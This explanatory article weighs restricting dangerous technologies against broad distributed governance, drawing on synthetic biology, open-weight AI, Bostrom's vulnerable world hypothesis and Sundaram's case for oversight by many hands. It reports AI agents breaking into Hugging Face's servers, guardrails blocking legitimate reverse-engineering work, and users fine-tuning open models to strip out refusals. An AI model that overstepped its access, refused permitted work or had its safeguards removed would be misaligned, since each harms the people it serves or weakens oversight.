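# Should access to dangerous technologies be restricted or broadly governed?

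## Two separate questions: who may use a technology, and who decides

Some technologies could let a handful of people do enormous harm. Governments, scientists and companies have argued about how to handle such technologies since the first atomic bombs, and they have repeatedly proposed two approaches. Restriction limits who can obtain or use the technology, or the knowledge and materials it needs. Distributed oversight shares governance among scientists, research institutions, funders, journals, regulators and the public, so that no single authority controls it. The two approaches mostly answer different questions, though people usually present them as opposites. Restriction concerns who may use a technology, and distributed oversight concerns who decides that and who checks the result.

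### Dual use

Most dangerous technologies are also useful, so nobody can simply abolish them. A technology, material or finding is called dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their DNA, is the standard example. Soumya Swaminathan, then chief scientist of the World Health Organization (WHO), describes its uses in medicine, energy and environmental clean-up in her foreword to WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). She warns that the same advances could make ordinary organisms more pathogenic, create new pathogens from synthetic DNA or bring back extinct ones.

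Software has the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use advanced commercial models to investigate, which partly involved reverse engineering, or taking code apart to work out what it does. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the models' safety guardrails blocked this work as an attack. Defenders reverse-engineer software to understand attackers, but attackers also do it to find weaknesses, so a filter that checks only the request will sometimes block the wrong person. Hugging Face finished the investigation with models it could run itself.

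### Four layers at which access can be limited

"Access" covers several different things, and it helps to separate four layers: knowledge, materials and instruments, services, and people.

Knowledge means findings, methods and designs. Journals can decline to publish a dangerous method, and many editors already assess manuscripts for dual-use risk. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges, however, that they do so voluntarily, unevenly and without an international standard. Funders can intervene before the finding exists. In July 2026, the US health department's preparedness office, ASPR, issued its *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), which rules out support, at home or abroad, for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

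Materials and instruments are the physical things a user needs, such as virus samples, enriched uranium or computer chips. For AI, the scarce item is computing power. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that limits on computing power can keep malicious actors from building or modifying large models. The same limits shut out poorer researchers.

When a technology is offered as a service, the user never holds it. A customer sends a request, and the provider can do the work or refuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the operator of an AI service can still do after launch: monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, patch the system or retire it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts and reported them.

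Restrictions on people work through training, vetting and licensing. Training is the mildest, since it turns nobody away. The draft policy in the US National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026) would make institutions responsible for training lead researchers, laboratory staff and members of their safety committees. Licensing is stricter because it bars anyone without a licence.

A limit on one layer of a technology, such as the tool, can fail because another layer, such as the knowledge needed to build it, stays open. Google researchers published a paper on a technique for copying visual styles with an image generator, but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Seger and colleagues report that one person rebuilt the technique in 11 days and then gave the code away.

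### Open-weight and closed AI models

For general-purpose AI, the choice of layer depends largely on what happens to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines or those of a licensed host, and users type a request and receive an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that most developers do not release the training data or process. Outsiders can therefore run and alter the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it.

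Once users have downloaded the model, they can copy it, modify it, run it on their own hardware or pass it on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that all of this can happen where the developer cannot see or influence it. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. A hospital might do this to keep patient records on site, and a university might do it to improve the model in a language that commercial developers neglect. Someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

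A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, because each copy is a file that works without the company. The company can take down its own page, change the licence or publish a safer version, but existing copies go on working. Users also upload altered versions, which other users alter again, so after a while there is no longer a single model to withdraw. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. Their view carries some weight here because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself. Waiting keeps both choices available, but it forgoes whatever good the open model would have done in the meantime.

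Anyone can download a frontier open-weight model, but running and fine-tuning one takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. There are also many arrangements between open and closed. A developer can give the weights to selected researchers, publish some components and withhold others, or offer structured access, which lets people use a model under conditions such as identity checks and monitoring without getting a copy of it.

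### Use and control

Seger and colleagues wrote their paper because companies kept promising to "democratise" AI but meant different things by it. They found four meanings: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, and influence over decisions about all three. The first three are about access, while the fourth is about governance. Broader governance need not lead to more access, because a public with a real say might well vote to keep a technology scarce. Democracies already restrict certain medicines by law, accept treaty limits on nuclear weapons, and regulate laboratories that handle hazardous materials.

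It is easy to confuse the question of who may use a technology with the question of who decides. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended its decision to publish its models by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". He was objecting to who had control, but his remedy was to widen use. Stability AI, itself unelected, had made the decision to publish, and Seger and colleagues observe that he was not addressing who should make such a high-stakes decision.

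A technology can benefit many people even if only a few may use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which mainly pharmaceutical researchers need and which others could use to find new toxins. A few designated users could run the tool, and the medicines could still go to everyone.

Use and control can each be narrow or wide, and real cases fill all four combinations.

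| | Few decide and check | Many decide and check |
|---|---|---|
| **Few may use it** | Meta's LLaMA model, early 2023 | Smallpox virus |
| **Many may use it** | Moonshot's Kimi K3 model | Genetic modification research at NIH-supported institutions |

Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to academic researchers and others, and it alone decided case by case whom to approve. About a week later someone leaked the weights onto a file-sharing network, which in effect made the model open without anyone having decided that it should be.

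Access to the smallpox virus is tightly restricted, but its supervision is broadly shared. Only two laboratories may keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the VECTOR institute in Russia's Novosibirsk region. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee with members from every WHO region that oversees all research on the live virus. In 2024, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, endorsed keeping the stocks, and it plans to review the matter by 2029.

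Independent experts are supposed to inspect each site every two years, but more than four years passed between the visits to VECTOR in February 2019 and October 2023, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. The latest inspection in Atlanta, in April and May 2026, found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026). Control by many countries also depends on those countries taking part. The United States, which holds one of the two stocks, was absent from the 2026 Assembly for the first time, and Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that it has lost its vote for 2027 over unpaid dues.

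The situation with Kimi K3, the most powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the reverse of that with smallpox. Moonshot chose to publish the model's weights, and people who had no part in that choice can now download the model and use it as they like.

Genetic modification is routine in American biology, and the researchers who use it answer to a local committee. Current NIH rules, quoted in the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*, require the committee to have at least five members. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. These rules apply to institutions that take NIH money, so a purely private laboratory can fall outside them.

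NIH proposed a replacement in August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The draft keeps the two outsiders and would require institutions to post committee minutes and incident reports publicly online. It would also let a single member approve some lower-risk classes of work on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid (NIH, 2026).

Who may use a technology and who decides are separate questions, but the answer to one can settle the other. A committee can tighten the conditions on a laboratory next year, but nobody can do the same for model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Whoever decides to publish a model's weights makes the last decision about that model that binds everyone, so it matters a good deal who decides.

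### How the debate developed

The argument began with the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it. Sundaram (2023) recounts in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that many thinkers of that generation wanted a world government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that science was disturbing the physical, biological and psychological basis of society, and he set four conditions for avoiding "vast upheavals and appalling suffering": a single world government with a monopoly on military force, enough economic equality to remove envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for individual initiative. World government came first because the other conditions depended on it. Yet the Pugwash conferences on arms control, one of Russell and Albert Einstein's chief legacies in this field, grew into a loose federation of national groups that raised their own money and worked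 in their own ways.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, shifted concern from governments to individuals. In "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could prove more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century because, as The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) summarized it, they "do not require massive research facilities". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, which states can watch. If knowledge is enough to do comparable damage, controlling materials no longer protects anyone. Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also complained, in a passage that Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* quotes, that the Pugwash meetings had started about 15 years too late.

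He proposed that researchers relinquish certain lines of work altogether, under a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, perhaps with help from new forms of intellectual property. The Register found the verification idea impractical.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared most of Joy's fears, and thought that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology came from miniaturisation across countless separate projects, so there was no single programme to stop, and that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

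He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design that would make self-copying machines fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, which is a restriction at the services layer. He supported regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance as well. He said he and Joy differed only on how broad the forbidden area should be.

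Self-replicating nanobots, which Kurzweil thought were probably more than two decades away, have still not appeared. The fear of a pathogen from an ordinary laboratory has lasted better. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised that kind of fear in his vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Sundaram replied in 2023 that Bostrom treats governance too much as command from above and neglects the training, norms and institutions that already guide scientists' work.

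By 2026 the dispute had extended to open-weight AI. In February, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) called for tiered release tied to safety tests, rather than a choice between open and closed. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need them too. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

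## The case that wide access makes civilisation fragile

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom turned Bill Joy's fear that individuals could cause mass destruction into an argument with defined terms. He thinks limiting access to dangerous materials helps with many technologies but fails against the worst ones, so he considers far more drastic measures.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has pulled one out yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wisdom.

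Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb, which turned out to be hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

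Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, universities would close their physics departments, and some of the physicists who lost their jobs would guess the reason. One might boast about it, and another might publish in protest. Spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it on their own anyway.

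Confiscating the ingredients instead would be difficult, because no modern society can do without metal, and pieces of glass would lie around for years after a ban. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without electricity or glass, and under constant police raids, with anyone who kept banned materials executed on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight nuclear wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

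*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Michael Nielsen, 2023) gives some reasons not to dismiss all this as a fantasy about physics that happens to be false. The energy in a nuclear weapon is surprisingly cheap. A kilotonne's worth of electricity would cost around 50,000 dollars. Nuclear weapons are expensive for other reasons, which nobody could have known before the 1930s. Even well-informed people misjudged the bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

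Nielsen also describes a planet whose inhabitants would not suspect how easily they could ruin it. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and magnesium dust covers its surface like sand. The inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and the idea of setting the ground alight would sound absurd until they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. One of them could then ignite the dust, and the burning magnesium would draw more oxygen from the carbon dioxide around it.

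Both stories make it hard to rule out a black ball on the grounds that nobody has found one, since people find dangerous things by understanding the world better and then searching deliberately. But neither story shows that a black ball exists on Earth.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

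Nick Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Every state tries to prevent murder, for example, and none succeeds completely. Second, global governance is limited, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved. Third, people and states have widely varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

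"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. In today's population of 8 billion, that death toll would be 1.2 billion. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world recovered most of the loss within a few years.

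Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a lower threshold because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He suggests that people who distrust government surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of a whole region.

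The word "unless" leaves open the possibility of changing the conditions that make a black ball fatal, so the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability can also close, for example when someone develops an affordable defence.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation. They differ in who does the damage and why.

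| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups | A few people want mass destruction, and it has become easy |
| **2a** | Safe first strike | States or other powerful actors | Their situation rewards a hugely destructive act |
| **2b** | Worse global warming | Very large numbers of ordinary people | Each gains from an act that does slight harm |
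| **0** | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people using a new technology | Nobody knows about the hidden danger |

In a Type 1 vulnerability, the easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to devastate civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. That would make terrorism much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could, in the same time, make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

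In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors have incentives to cause destruction. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, partly because submarines are hard to find. Neither could expect to gain much by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Each side would then have had a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted war.

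A Type 2b disaster can happen without a powerful actor. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary emissions might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. Each driver and factory owner would have contributed only a little to the disaster, and each would have had a good private reason to keep emitting.

Type 0 covers accidents that nobody could reasonably be expected to foresee. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*), because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. In 1942, physicists at the Manhattan Project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it would not. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was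 in the lithium calculation and not the one about the atmosphere. A less likely example is his "strangelets" scenario, in which a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet.

Only Type 1 depends mainly on wide access. Keeping nuclear weapons out of private hands does little to reduce the danger of a safe first strike, because that danger comes from the states that still have them. In the global warming case, many people have access to the harmful activity, but the harm arises because so many of them want to use it. If only one in a million people who could drive chose to, there would be no problem. A single well-meaning laboratory could set off a hidden hazard, and it would probably have held a licence.

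This limits how far the hypothesis supports restriction. Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligent AI as a possible real-world case of Type 2a, because a leading developer might launch a system before it was safe, for fear that a less careful rival would launch first. Confining the technology to a few companies would leave that incentive in place.

### Why the number of people with access matters

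The Type 1 argument comes down to a multiplication. The figures below are an illustration and not a forecast.

*Expected attackers = people with access × share of them willing to attack*

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At a rate of exactly one in a million, we would expect 8,000 attackers if all 8 billion people could use the technology. If only 100,000 licensed specialists could use it, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that the group contained any attackers.

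Cutting access in this way divides the expected number of attackers by 80,000. Changing people's motives could hardly reduce it as much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because the power of a future weapon is so uncertain. If a technology let an average person kill a million people, he argues, it might about as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 attackers who each kill a million, but only 12 who each kill a hundred million. Halving the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would leave more than enough in both cases. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a plain-language version of the argument from 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe conclude that the residual would have to shrink to virtually nobody before the risk fell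 much.

The calculation assumes that specialists are as likely to want mass murder as anyone else, which may well be wrong. Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career to lose. The ability and the motive may therefore rarely occur in the same person. If so, the true figure for the specialists is below 0.1, and restriction looks even better.

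Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by giving a "disturbed loner" the skills of a trained virologist. AI would then raise both numbers in the multiplication, because far more people would have access and the newcomers would be more likely to misuse it. Nielsen (2025) likewise argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, rather than machines escaping control.

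Some specialists are exceptions, however. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who appears to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. A determined attacker might also train as a specialist. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which builds a model from the same two quantities, treats this as the extreme case, in which one person who learns the skill in order to end civilisation is enough to do so.

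The illustration also assumes that everyone willing to attack tries and succeeds. Amodei says the best objection to his own view is the gap between what a tool makes possible and what people do with it. Disturbed people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and disease may not appeal to them as a weapon. He considers this "very flimsy protection", but it means that far fewer than 8,000 people might go through with an attack.

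Restrictions can also leak. If a method meant for 100,000 specialists reached 1 per cent of the world's population, 80 million people would have it. At a rate of one attacker per million people, the expected number of attackers would be 80, compared with 8,000 if everyone had access. A leaky restriction therefore helps if each attacker can destroy one city, but it helps very little if a single attacker can kill billions. The benefit also shrinks over time. If the licensed workforce replaced itself every ten years, a million people would pass through it in a century, and the expected number of attackers among them would be one.

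### Why most countermeasures are partial

Bostrom does not rely on restriction, although the arithmetic makes it look like the obvious answer. He reviews the available measures and finds that nearly all of them work only for some technologies or only for a while.

Bostrom thinks it unrealistic to give up technological development altogether, because inventors would have to stop nearly everywhere, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favour abandoning particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let someone make weapons-grade material with less energy and a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that risk. He also wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but this offers no lasting solution where defence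 is much harder than attack.

A secret is harder to keep when more people can reveal it. If 100 scientists each had an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous method, the chance that at least one would publish it would be about 63 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues named a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the one most optimistic about the consequences in effect decides for everyone. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the article's author believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment.

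Keeping a discovery completely secret would not stop someone else from making it. Bostrom therefore regards censorship as "at best a stopgap measure". He admits that his evidence is biased, because a successful attempt to suppress a finding might never appear in the public record.

His argument depends on whether materials and instruments can be restricted. He calls restriction a great way to deal with some threats, and cites real nuclear weapons as a technology that depended on something scarce. But restriction fails if too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or if everyone already has them when the dangerous idea is discovered. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the ingredients are already too widespread for the authorities to control.

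The remaining measures do not fill that gap. The threat of punishment deters most people, but by definition it does not deter someone who would destroy civilisation whatever happened to them. Greater caution could help with a hidden hazard, but only if less cautious people did not go ahead anyway. It would do almost nothing to stop a person who wanted the disaster.

Vetting people is more promising, at least at first. A new technology may require special equipment and expertise for several years, so only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening applicants more closely would then reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare more durable protections. The United States already requires suitability checks for staff with access to dangerous pathogens. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the existing rules. Countries do not coordinate them, so a bad actor can look for a country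 with laxer rules. The rules also focus on physical samples, even though information and technique are becoming the greater concern.

He considers only two measures general enough. One is extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals and small groups. The other is global governance strong enough to stop states from using a black ball destructively or ignoring what happens within their borders. Some technologies would require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if its reasons were admirable, such as respect for a constitutional right to privacy.

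This part of Bostrom's argument is valid only for the extreme case. He shows that restricting materials cannot be a general solution, but not that it will fail for any particular technology. His own reasoning supports guarding chokepoints, meaning scarce materials, instruments, suppliers or services that users cannot do without.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a system called the High-tech Panopticon to show what preventive policing might involve at full strength. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view,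 or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.

People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom thinks that monitoring everyone in the world may soon be affordable. At a hypothetical price of around 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about 1.1 trillion dollars a year, less than 1 per cent of global GDP. He does not claim that anyone could run the system at that price today. He adds that it might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, if it worked as intended.

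Surveillance would have to stop almost every attacker. If it stopped 99.9 per cent of the 8,000 attackers in the earlier illustration, eight would still get through. Eight destroyed cities would be horrifying but would probably fall short of Bostrom's threshold. If each attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, however, surveillance would have failed. Bostrom and van der Merwe accept this, and write that for a sufficiently destructive and easy technology, even one person who evaded surveillance would be "completely unacceptable".

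Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build such a system if they waited until a black ball appeared. A laboratory might publish a paper one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Building a worldwide surveillance network would take years, and international agreement could take longer. Bostrom cites the Cold War, when both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them and still disarmed only to a limited extent.

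He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that even this would make oppression more likely, since a future government could turn it on for its own purposes. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to consent before it could operate. A narrower version would put tags only on people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

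Political support for preventive measures might come quickly after an attack. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had already been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such a warning, that support might never appear, and a pathogen that killed billions on its first release would give no warning.

### Milder proposals and open questions

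For now, Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. Most of his examples come from biotechnology. Laboratories could run background checks on staff who do certain kinds of work and monitor them more closely. Governments could require licences for do-it-yourself genetic engineering, whose benefits he doubts. A small number of closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so customers would no longer need their own synthesis machines. Suppliers could check more carefully who their customers are.

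Some of Bostrom's proposals would spread oversight across many institutions rather than rely on a central authority. He wants funders and ethics committees to consider whether a hoped-for result would make bioterrorism easier, as well as whether an experiment could hurt laboratory workers or test subjects. He also wants better protection for whistleblowers. Bostrom and van der Merwe add that governments could give the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, more money and the power to verify compliance. Bostrom cautions that these measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

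He is also more tentative about the large claims than his reputation for advocating mass surveillance suggests. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the case for stronger policing and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he gives no figure for that probability. He acknowledges serious arguments on the other side, including that surveillance could help despots, and does not say which side is stronger overall.

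The policing he has in mind is narrow in principle. His argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. He is less reassuring about global governance. He notes that one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency would in theory be enough, as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

Much therefore depends on how likely a black ball is, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He sees a range of positions between the two views, and suspects that many disputes about dangerous technology are really about where in that range the world lies.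 For most of his life he implicitly believed in a friendly world and thought that societies should pursue basic science aggressively, limiting only obviously harmful applications. He now doubts that this principle can hold forever. He wants its replacement to keep most of the benefits of an open, liberal society, but has not yet worked out what it would be.

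## The case for oversight by many hands

Bostrom looks for measures strong enough to stop the worst technology anyone might invent. Sundaram, in her 2023 chapter, starts instead by asking why scientists choose one line of work over another, and who could influence that choice before anything dangerous exists.

### Steering as well as regulating

Sundaram thinks debates about science policy keep offering two options, and she rejects the choice between them. An authority can decide in advance which research is safe and useful and direct scientists towards it, or science can be left to a market of ideas, perhaps with insurance that makes risky work expensive. Insurance doesn't help with the largest risks, because no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Central direction works only if the authority foresees the danger, and she considers science too varied, and scientists' incentives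 too mixed, for any single top-down approach to be enough.

She defines governance as how technologies are "shaped and steered". This includes laws and treaties, but also what doctoral students learn, which projects funders pay for and what colleagues think. A regulator who acts only as a gatekeeper usually sees a project after the researchers have chosen a question and a method. Steering can influence those earlier choices, and can encourage useful work as well as block harmful work.

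Sundaram discusses a drawback of acting early, known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to shape when people know least about its effects. She therefore wants many kinds of scientists to advise policymakers at every stage, not only the few whose fields are already considered dangerous.

### How the levers change a researcher's work

Training affects which risks a researcher notices. Sundaram suspects that many scientists think of risk as the harm an experiment might do to them and their labmates. She would add compulsory teaching on existential risk to science degrees, adapted to each discipline, so that students learn to ask what other people could do with a result.

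A student who has an ethical concern about their research may not be able to act on it. In the natural sciences, doctoral students depend on a lead researcher for money, materials and usually their topic, and the lead researcher has a career to protect. Sundaram wants universities to treat ethics as a core part of scientific education, so that students can raise concerns without their supervisor's approval.

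**Institutional review** is more direct, although Sundaram does not treat it as a separate lever. A biosafety committee can make a researcher change or drop an experiment. But a committee mostly judges what people submit, so it also needs someone in the laboratory willing to speak up.

**Funding** determines which questions scientists can afford to study. Funders can attach conditions or refuse to pay, as the US health department now does for dangerous gain-of-function work. Sundaram is more interested in scientists refusing the money. She reports that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment gives more than £8.5 million to over 50 universities through an outreach programme. She wants such relationships at least made public, which would force a department to defend them to its staff and students.

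Professional standards can give a scientist a recognised reason to turn down an assignment. Most existing codes cover conduct within the discipline, such as plagiarism or research participants' consent, and Sundaram would add responsibility for global harm. She also thinks the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention could ask institutions to nominate working scientists for its expert meetings, so that the same specialists do not attend every year.

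Publication norms work because scientists build careers on papers. Sundaram cites the legal scholar Silja Voeneky, who argues that a research moratorium can be more effective than a treaty if the field agrees on it and journals refuse to publish work that violates it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS took a milder step in 2020 by requiring authors to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work. This makes authors think about misuse, but only after they have done the research.

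**Research culture** influences whether people take any of this seriously, and it varies widely between fields. Medicine has had codes of ethics for centuries, while software developers began to take ethics seriously only after a public outcry over privacy. Sundaram finds little work in pathogen research on ethical questions beyond the legally required safety assessments, and says that outsiders have usually raised the concerns. This is a difficulty for her argument, because Bostrom thinks a black ball is most likely to come from biology, but it supports her view that a field should not be left to oversee itself.

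### Amateur biologists and AI engineers

Sundaram's test case is do-it-yourself biology, which people practise outside universities and companies. She interviewed practitioners and found that many work in shared laboratories with their own rules, unlike the "lone wolf" engineering a pathogen in a garage whom writers on existential risk often worry about. Some of these laboratories interview and screen applicants, require people to work in pairs or groups, and make a code of ethics a condition of membership. In 2020, several laboratory leaders and safety experts published a biosafety handbook for the field.

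Members of community laboratories have a selfish reason to be careful, since one bad incident could ruin all their reputations. But interviews with people in these laboratories provide little evidence about those who avoid such places. Sundaram accepts that some amateurs work entirely alone.

Her other case is activism by people who work on AI, drawing on *Activism by the AI Community* (Haydn Belfield, 2020). In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. Also that April, 50 researchers boycotted the South Korean university KAIST over a suspected autonomous weapons project with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

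Belfield attributes these successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power. Skilled AI researchers were scarce, so employers could not easily replace those who objected. A small British survey suggested that 16 per cent of people working in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall. Google also depended on the goodwill of ordinary users. Managers and the US government seem to have thought that they alone would decide on military AI, but employees had a veto too.

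That veto was fragile. Belfield warned in 2020 that a growing supply of researchers could weaken it and that a larger community might be less united. He also noted that companies such as Palantir, which sell to a few large clients, are less vulnerable to public opinion, so a refusal at Google may only move the work to another company. Two months after Google gave up on Maven, its employees learned of a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote that staff protests "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

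### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

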